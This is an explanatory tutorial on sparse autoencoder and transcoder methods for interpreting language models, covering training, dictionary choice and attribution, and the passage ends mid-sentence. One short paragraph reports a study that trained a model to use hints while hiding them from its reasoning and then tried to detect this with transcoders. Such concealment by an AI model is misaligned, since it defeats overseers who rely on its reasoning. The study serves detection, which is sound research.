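# The standard sparse autoencoder pipeline for interpreting language models: training, identifying features and attributing behaviour

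## What the pipeline is and what it assumes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into parts a person can name. Since 2023, researchers have developed a standard procedure for explaining language models with SAEs. A researcher records a model's internal activity over a large body of text, trains an SAE on the recording, and labels each part based on the passages that activate it. To explain a particular behaviour, the researcher then estimates which parts produced it, and tests the estimate by changing those parts and running the model again. The procedure assumes that language models store information in a particular way.

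### Inside a language model

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and produces a score for every possible next token. For each token it holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, written $x$. The list is 512 numbers long in Pythia-70M, a small open model that interpretability researchers often study, and much longer in commercial models. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

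A layer has two components, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector at "feels" can include information about "John" from earlier in the sentence. The MLP processes each token separately through a row of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The simplest such function, ReLU, sets negative sums to zero. A second set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into the update that the MLP adds to the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, the scores for the possible next tokens.

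Anyone who has the model's weights can print every one of these numbers. Working out what they stand for is much harder.

### Concepts as directions, and more of them than dimensions

Single neurons, the obvious units to examine, are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Single coordinates of the residual stream are even less promising. One could rotate the coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate without changing the model's outputs, so there is little reason to expect any one coordinate to be meaningful.

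The alternative is to look for directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the vector for a token is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength: $x \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$. The best-known evidence predates transformers. In some models that represent words as vectors, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also argues that a neuron can pick out a direction in one step because it computes a weighted sum, whereas a concept stored nonlinearly would take several layers to extract. The hypothesis concerns only how a model stores concepts, so detecting sarcasm may take many layers of nonlinear computation even if the model represents the result as a single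 direction.

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had to store five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions, with a ReLU at the output. Each concept can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper. When all five concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

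The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and arrows that are not neighbours overlap by about −0.81. If only concept 1 is on, at strength 1, then measuring the vector along each arrow gives 1 for concept 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values and a small threshold removes the 0.31s, leaving only concept 1. If concepts 1 and 3 are on together, their arrows mostly cancel and their sum points exactly along arrow 2. The measurement then gives 0.62 for concept 2, which is absent, and 0.19 for each of the two that are present. This interference is acceptable only if such coincidences are rare. With thousands of dimensions the overlaps are far smaller, but the trade-off is the same.

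If a model does store concepts this way, the directions might be recoverable. The argument for using a *sparse* dictionary comes from compressed sensing, where mathematicians have shown that one can often reconstruct a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most of the long list is zero.

None of this proves that large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) extends the theory with proofs about how concepts divide up the available dimensions, but these also concern toy models. Mixed neurons aren't proof either, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts. Only one context can occur at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron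 fires in one context only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though the model has no superposition. Some interpretability researchers also dispute how mixed neurons are.

### The pipeline on one sentence

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) investigated what inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, made it favour "sad" over "happy" as the next word after *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*. Completing this sentence requires a small inference.

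They began by running text through the model and recording the residual stream at the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On these recordings they trained an SAE with 1,048,576 units, called features. Each feature has an encoder direction, which decides when it turns on, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which it adds when it is on. The trained dictionary rewrites any activation vector as

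$$x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $e$ is the reconstruction error, the part that the dictionary misses. Training keeps $e$ small while also keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero. On an average token fewer than 300 of the million features were on, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

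The next step was to label the features. One fired most strongly on passages in which somebody wants time alone, and another fired on crying, grief and mourning. The labels are guesses, which is easy to forget at this stage. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both a unit of the dictionary and the concept that the model supposedly holds, which assumes that the two match.

Many features are on at any token, and most have nothing to do with John's mood. To find the ones that influenced the output, Templeton and colleagues computed the gradient $g$ of the difference between the logits for "sad" and "happy" with respect to $x$. The attribution of a feature is then $z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$, an estimate of how much this difference would fall if the feature were turned off. The features for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the highest attributions. Ranking features only by activation was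 less informative. After setting aside features that fire at the start of any text, they found that the second and third most active features were one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone".

An attribution is a linear approximation, and the model is nonlinear. Scaling Monosemanticity therefore also set each active feature to zero, one at a time, reran the model, and measured the change. The measured effects correlated at 0.8 with the estimates, and the same two features had the largest effects. The sadness feature was active at "John feels", which suggests that the model had already partly inferred his mood by the middle layer. The other feature's separate effect suggests that later layers were still using the statement itself. This account is plausible, but it covers only one sentence at one layer, and up to a third of the variance is in $e$, which nobody can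 interpret.

Researchers can also attribute behaviour by multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives the tokens that the feature promotes directly. This is most informative near the end of the model. To follow a chain of steps through many layers, they build an attribution graph, which maps how the active features affect one another and the output on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used one to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

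### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Dictionary learning is much older than language models. Neuroscientists used it in the 1990s to study the visual cortex. Yun and colleagues applied it to transformers in 2021, and soon after the toy-model work, an interim report by Sharkey and colleagues proposed using sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. Two papers established the method in the autumn of 2023.

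Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, which took under an hour on a single graphics processor. In a simple example of the full pipeline, they found a feature that fired on apostrophes and showed that removing it lowered the logit for a following "s" more than that of any other token. Labels written by a language model predicted the activations of SAE features better than those of directions found by older methods such as principal component analysis, though the advantage had nearly vanished by the last layer. The SAE reconstructions also lost information. Substituting them for the real activations at one layer raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

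Bricken and colleagues worked with a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. The feature they studied most thoroughly responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron matched the feature. The neuron whose activity tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

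It was unclear whether these results would hold in a large model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they set this feature to ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The features did not cover everything the model knew. For example, it could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. Roughly 65% of the 34 million features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

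A month later Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the features were dead. To measure what the dictionary missed, they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

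### Four different claims

A result from this pipeline can mean several things, and papers do not always distinguish between them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and distinguishes four claims. The table applies them to the sadness feature.

| Claim | What it means for the sadness feature | Evidence it needs |
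|---|---|---|
| Recoverability: the dictionary recovers real structure | The model has a sadness direction at this layer, and the feature lies along it | Recovery of known directions in synthetic data; only indirect checks in a real model |
| Semantic interpretability: the label is right | The feature fires on sadness, and not on emotional scenes in general | Correct predictions on unseen text, including near misses |
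| Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation names computations that the model really uses | The model normally reaches "sad" by way of this feature | Controlled interventions, and tests of other routes to the same answer |
| Behavioural utility: the feature is useful | Monitoring or steering with the feature works for a stated task | Comparison with simpler methods on that task, with side effects measured |

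Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a grading in which selected activating examples give weak support for a label, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect gives moderate support for a mechanism. The analysis of John's sentence provides roughly moderate support for a mechanism.

Recoverability is the hardest of the four to check, since nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real model. Experiments on synthetic data show that it can depend heavily on how many features the dictionary keeps per input. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite one with 128 known directions, in which a dictionary that kept 20 features per input recovered 98.4% of the directions, while the same kind of dictionary recovered 23.4% when it kept 50.

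A successful intervention can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example, adapted from an argument by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose a model's internal state is three numbers and its output is the sum of the second and third. On input A the state is (2, 0, 1), and on input B it is (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the whole difference comes from the third number. A researcher who thinks the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ carries the answer tests this by running the model on B and replacing the component along $v$ with its value from A. The state becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output becomes 1, which matches A's output, even though the third number is still 0. The output changed because the patch used the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which is normally zero. The example doesn't show how often trained features behave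 like this, but a changed output alone cannot rule it out.

Usefulness depends on the task as much as on the feature. Features that track which language a text is in help with controlling the language of a model's replies. The same features interfere with multilingual search, and one group improved retrieval by removing them.

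## Choosing where to read the model and which kind of dictionary to train

The dictionary used to analyse John's sentence read the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and rebuilt the vector it read. A researcher can choose to record a different vector, and can also train a dictionary to predict what a component does to a vector instead of rebuilding it. These choices come first because they limit which questions the features can later help answer.

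### What each site contains

For one token, a layer of a typical transformer does two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{in}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{in}}), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the attention term also depends on the earlier tokens. Researchers usually record the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream $x_{\text{out}}$.

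The residual stream is a running sum, so at "feels" it can include an inference about John's mood from any earlier layer. That makes it the natural place to check whether the model represents a concept at all, but it doesn't show which component added the concept. An attention output contains only what one layer's attention moved to this token from others, and an MLP output contains only what one MLP added. If layer 10 computed that John is sad, an SAE on the MLP output of layer 20 may show no sadness feature, even though the information is still in the residual stream.

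McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs at all three sites in every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models. Substituting the reconstructions for the real activations worsened the model's predictions more at the residual stream than at the other two sites, although the SAEs missed a similar share of the variance at each. This is expected, since an error in the residual stream affects everything the model has computed so far, while an error in an MLP output affects only one addition to the stream.

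### Picking a layer

The usual starting point is a middle layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that features in early layers tend to fire on specific tokens or groups of closely related tokens, and that features in late layers tend to promote specific next tokens. More abstract features were common in the middle layers. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gave the same reason for studying the middle layer of a five-layer model.

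This is only a rule of thumb, and it assumes the researcher is looking for something abstract. A question about spelling probably calls for an earlier layer, and a question about how the model settles on a particular word calls for a later one. A middle layer also cannot contain an inference that the model makes in a later layer. Researchers can hedge by training dictionaries at several depths. McDougall and colleagues trained their widest range of dictionaries at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, which corresponds to layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

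### Four kinds of dictionary

An SAE reconstructs the activation vector it reads, while a transcoder describes an MLP's computation by predicting the MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) was the first paper to evaluate transcoders rigorously, though others had suggested the idea earlier. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) added a linear connection from input to output, creating the skip transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

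In the formulas below, $x$ is the dictionary's input vector, $y$ is the MLP's output, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets most feature activations to zero. Superscripts indicate the layer.

| Dictionary | Feature activations | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAE | $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ | $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$ | $x$ |
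| Per-layer transcoder | $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ | $\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$ | $y = \text{MLP}(x)$ |
| Skip transcoder | $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ | $\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + W_{\text{skip}}x + b_{\text{dec}}$ | $y = \text{MLP}(x)$ |
| CLT | $z^{\ell} = \sigma(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell})$ | $\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}z^{k}$ | $y^{\ell}$, for every layer $\ell$ |

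The SAE and the per-layer transcoder have the same architecture and differ only in the target. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders to minimise

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where the first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards sparsity. Replacing $\text{MLP}(x)$ with $x$, and $\hat{y}$ with $\hat{x}$, gives the corresponding loss for an SAE.

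The shortcut $W_{\text{skip}}$ handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that is close to linear, so the transcoder does not need features for it. Without the shortcut, a transcoder with a given set of 32 active features can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions, while a real MLP can respond along hundreds. The drawback is that the shortcut adds a dense, unlabelled matrix to the dictionary.

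A CLT trains all its layers together. Its reconstruction loss adds up the errors at every layer:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2.$$

Its sparsity loss is

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, z^{\ell}_i\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of a feature's decoder directions joined into one long vector, and the researcher sets $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the sum roughly counts the active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vector stops the CLT from lowering the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the decoder to compensate.

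### Why transcoder features connect linearly

Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and wants to know how a feature in the first affects a feature in the second. The effect passes through the MLP's neurons, and how a neuron responds to one feature depends on its other inputs. For example, a neuron might compute $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1.5)$, where $p$ is the activation of a feature for surnames and $q$ that of a feature for Poland. When $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, the sum is −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero and a small change in $p$ has no effect. When $p = 1$ and $q = 1$, the neuron outputs 0.5, and a small increase in $p$ raises the output by the same amount. The link from the surname feature to the neuron therefore has strength 0 on one prompt and 1 on the other. Real SAE features usually involve many neurons, each with its own threshold. The researcher can average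 the strength of a link over many prompts, but the average may not be close to its strength on any of them.

A transcoder could represent this neuron as a single feature that reads $p$ and $q$ with fixed weights and turns on when their sum passes 1.5. The nonlinearity now sits inside the feature, and all that happens between features is addition. An earlier feature $i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is its decoder direction. A later feature $j$ takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction $w_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is therefore

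$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot w_j).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so a researcher can study the connection without running any text through the model. Dunefsky and colleagues used this to measure how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate a feature. For one feature at the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly pieces of Polish surnames.

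Two other parts of the model are still nonlinear. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others, and normalisation rescales the vector before each component reads it. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at the values they take on the prompt under study. The total input to a feature, before its threshold, is then linear. This analysis describes the transcoder, and it applies to the original model only as far as the transcoder imitates the MLP faithfully.

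### How transcoders compare with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than SAE features. They judged 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each was, and found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. This difference is too small to be meaningful with samples of this size.

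Paulo and colleagues found a larger difference using automated scoring. One of their scores, detection, measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's label to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. On Pythia-160M, with 32 of 32,768 features active per token, detection accuracy was 70.2% for SAEs, 78.7% for plain transcoders and 80.9% for skip transcoders. They also measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when a dictionary's output replaced the real MLP output. The increases were 1.10%, 1.23% and 0.73% respectively, so the plain transcoder was easier to interpret than the SAE but slightly less accurate, while the skip transcoder was better on both measures. On Gemma 2 2B, skip transcoders scored 79.6% on detection against 75.8% for SAEs, and increased loss by 0.53% against 1.60%. The smaller loss increase is a strong result because an SAE's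 input is the same vector it has to reconstruct.

However, these SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. The experiment supports replacing MLP-output SAEs with skip transcoders, but it gives much less evidence about SAEs on the residual stream, which are used to answer a different question.

Korznikov and colleagues checked learned features against known ones. They trained a small language model on children's stories with an MLP of 8,192 neurons per layer, of which exactly 8 can be active at a time, and then trained an SAE and a transcoder with the same width and sparsity. For each neuron, they found the direction in each dictionary closest to the one the neuron writes. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher at other sparsity levels and with two other training methods. The test favours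 transcoders, since the MLP in this model has almost exactly the form of a transcoder, but even the transcoder's match was far from perfect.

In ordinary models, many transcoder features are copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that features closely matching a single neuron account for about half of all feature activations in late layers. It also found that keeping only the most active neurons and training one linear correction preserved the model's output better than transcoders did, although this reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. It is probably worth trying the neurons before training transcoders for late layers.

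### What a cross-layer transcoder costs and what it can hide

Ameisen and colleagues introduced CLTs for circuit tracing because models often strengthen the same concept over several layers. Transcoders trained layer by layer then learn a near-copy at each step, while a CLT can use one feature for the whole sequence, which makes attribution graphs shorter. Their largest CLTs had these results:

| Model | Features | Reconstruction error | L0 |
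|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

The error is normalised and averaged over layers. It matters more than you would expect from the percentages, because errors compound when the cross-layer transcoder replaces every MLP at once. With this replacement, the 18-layer model's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded those easy for the model.

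CLTs are also large. A feature in the first layer of a 26-layer model has 26 decoder directions. Features in later layers have fewer, and on average a CLT has roughly 13 times as many decoder parameters per feature as a per-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. With 5 million features for the 9B model and three times as much text, it would take about 3,844 hours. They found that CLTs did as well as per-layer transcoders or better with the same training compute, because they need fewer features.

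The more serious objection is that the sparsity loss can make the dictionary less faithful to the model's computation. A feature adds at most $\lambda$ to this loss on each token, however many layers it writes to. Even before the tanh levels off, a feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a joined decoder of length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features would have a total length of 4. An early feature that writes the final result directly therefore receives a smaller penalty than a chain of features that passes through the intermediate steps.

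*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced its outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features, so it missed the second step of the network's computation. Per-layer transcoders cannot take this shortcut, because each has to predict its own MLP's output from that MLP's input.

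The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the same project found that a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers throughout. Ameisen and colleagues themselves noticed a possible case on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another across layers but the CLT's graph did not. If the model does work that way, the CLT's simpler account is wrong.

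### Training several layers without relearning the same features

Most of what is in the residual stream at one layer is still there a few layers later, so Paulo and colleagues consider it wasteful to train a separate residual-stream SAE on each layer. They recommend transcoders for covering more than one layer, since nearby MLPs yield different features.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, proposed a way to keep using SAEs. For two chosen layers, they fit a linear map $A$ and a constant $c$ that predict the later activation from the earlier one, and train the later SAE only on what the prediction misses:

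$$r = x^{\text{later}} - (A\,x^{\text{earlier}} + c).$$

Adding the prediction back gives a reconstruction of the full activation. Replacing the activations at several layers of Gemma 2 9B with their reconstructions in a single run raised the prediction loss by 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs, depending on the spacing of the layers, and by 0.74 to 1.09 for these residualised SAEs.

However, on Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs did better than residualised ones in this kind of run when very few features were active. They were also usually better at removing an irrelevant attribute from a classifier without harming its performance on the real task. Residualised features represent what is new since the earlier layer, so they are a poor choice for listing everything the model represents at one point.

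### Using an existing dictionary

Many projects can use published dictionaries instead of training their own. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at the three sites, as well as transcoders with and without a skip connection, in widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. Four depths have more settings, including residual-stream SAEs with a million features. The two smallest models also have CLTs. McDougall and colleagues found in their tests that skip connections improved reconstruction for both transcoders and CLTs.

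Trained dictionaries are also available for other models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses open transcoders for Qwen3 with 163,840 features each. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists residual-stream SAEs that Alibaba released for Qwen3.5-27B in May 2026.

An open dictionary will return features for any vector of the right length, even one from the wrong model or layer, so the researcher should first check that the model version, layer number and exact recording point all match. For example, Gemma Scope 2 counts layers from zero, and its transcoders read the MLP's input after normalisation. On a fine-tuned model, the researcher should also measure L0, the reconstruction error and the rise in prediction loss on the text of interest, and compare them with the same figures for the original model. If they are much worse, a short round of further training may be enough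 to fix this. McDougall and colleagues made their chat-model SAEs this way, by further training the base-model SAEs on the chat models' own replies.

A dictionary trained on the original model can have good average scores on the fine-tuned model and still miss what fine-tuning changed, because it was trained before the model learned any new concepts. Singhal and Kumar tried to exploit this mismatch in *Believe it or Not*. They trained a small Gemma 3 model to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its reasoning, then used CLTs made for the original model to look for anomalies.

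*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 features and an L0 between 30 and 60 for finding features linked to a behavioural trait. For tracing circuits, it recommends skip transcoders at every layer and suggests the 16,000-feature versions when compute is limited. The table covers other common goals.

| Goal | Dictionary | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Find, monitor or steer a concept | Residual-stream SAE, starting at a middle layer | Does not show which component produced the concept |
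| See what attention brought to a token | Attention-output SAE | Does not explain why attention looked where it did |
| Understand what one MLP computes | Skip transcoder on that layer | Leaves the linear shortcut unexplained |
| Trace a chain of steps through the model | Skip transcoders on every layer | Long graphs with near-copies of the same feature |
| Get a shorter graph of the same chain | CLT | Expensive, and can skip intermediate steps |
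| Replace activations at several layers at once | Residualised SAEs | Weaker when very few features are active |

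## Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is trained much like any other small neural network, but on activation vectors. The difficulty is keeping only a few features active for each token without distorting their strengths or leaving much of the dictionary unused.

### The training loop

The usual encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

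Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a feature's encoder direction, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction $d_i$. Some implementations don't subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ before encoding, which doesn't change what the SAE can represent because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb the difference. A feature's pre-activation, $\pi_i$, is the number that goes into $\sigma$.

1. Run the language model over a large body of text and record the activation vector at the chosen site for every token.
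2. Shuffle the vectors. Tokens from the same passage have similar activations, so an unshuffled batch contains less variety than its size suggests.
3. Divide all the vectors by one constant to give them a standard average size, so that the same settings work at different layers.
4. Set $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the centre of a sample of activations. Choose random decoder directions of length 1 and copy them into the encoder.
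5. Take a batch of a few thousand vectors and compute $z$, $\hat{x}$ and the loss.
6. Compute the gradients, remove the part of each decoder gradient that would only change the direction's length, and update the weights with Adam, a standard optimiser.
7. Rescale every decoder direction to length 1, and go back to step 5 with a new batch.

Storing activations takes a lot of disk space. An activation vector in Google's Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so 500 million vectors take up about 2.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. Many researchers therefore generate activations during training and keep only a shuffled buffer of them. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that generating activations or reading them from disk often takes up much of the training time.

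### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The early SAEs used ReLU for $\sigma$ and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser dictionary. Without step 7, training could lower this penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions. Penalising $z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ instead of $z_i$ also prevents this, and the CLT's loss uses a similar approach.

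Ideally, the penalty would count the active features, but that count has no useful gradient. The L1 penalty used instead also depends on how strongly each feature is active, so it pushes strengths below their true values, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose there is one feature, with a decoder direction of length 1 and a true strength of 1. If the SAE assigns it strength $z$, the loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the strength that minimises the loss is 0.5, even though a strength of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly with the same single feature.

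Dividing the average of $\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2$ by the average of $\hat{x} \cdot x$ measures shrinkage in a trained SAE. The result is 1 if there is no shrinkage, and 0.5 in the example. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that it fell further below 1 as they raised $\lambda$.

Scaling the activations back up after training fixes only part of the problem caused by the L1 penalty. In one experiment, researchers froze an SAE's directions and trained only a new scale and shift for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the improvement that a better training method gave, so the L1 penalty must also lead to worse directions.

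### A forward pass by hand

ReLU has a second fault, which appears even without a penalty. Take three features whose encoder and decoder directions are both (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with all biases zero, and the input $x = (1.2, 0.1)$. The pre-activations are

$$1.2, \qquad 0.1, \qquad 0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.8.$$

All three values are positive, so all three features are active after the ReLU. The third gets 0.8 mostly because its direction overlaps with the first feature's, and the decoder then adds the same content twice.

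| Rule | Feature activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.2, 0.1, 0.8 | (1.68, 0.74) | 0.64 |
| TopK with $k = 1$ | 1.2, 0, 0 | (1.2, 0) | 0.01 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.9 | 1.2, 0, 0 | (1.2, 0) | 0.01 |

Keeping only the largest activation, or only those above 0.9, gives a reconstruction that is both sparser and more accurate.

A ReLU SAE could turn off the third feature here with a bias of −0.8. But that bias would also reduce the feature's activation to 0.2 on the input (0.6, 0.8), where it is present at strength 1. With ReLU, the same bias determines whether a feature is on and how strong it is, so removing false positives makes the true activations too small. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for using a threshold.

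### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

A Gated SAE makes the two decisions separately:

$$z = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

The first factor is 1 for features that are on and 0 for the rest, the second estimates their strengths, and $\odot$ multiplies the two feature by feature. Both use the same encoder directions, up to a scale for each feature, so the SAE is only slightly larger. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations, so it does not penalise the strengths. Because a 0-or-1 gate passes back no gradient, the loss has a third term that trains the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct $x$ through a frozen copy of the decoder. This increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters,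 Gated SAEs had almost no shrinkage, and at many sites they needed half as many active features for the same fidelity.

JumpReLU gets the same separation from one learned threshold $\theta_i$ per feature:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. This penalises the right quantity, but for a single input the loss is flat as $\theta_i$ moves, except for a jump when it crosses $\pi_i$. The *average* loss over many inputs does change smoothly, and its slope is

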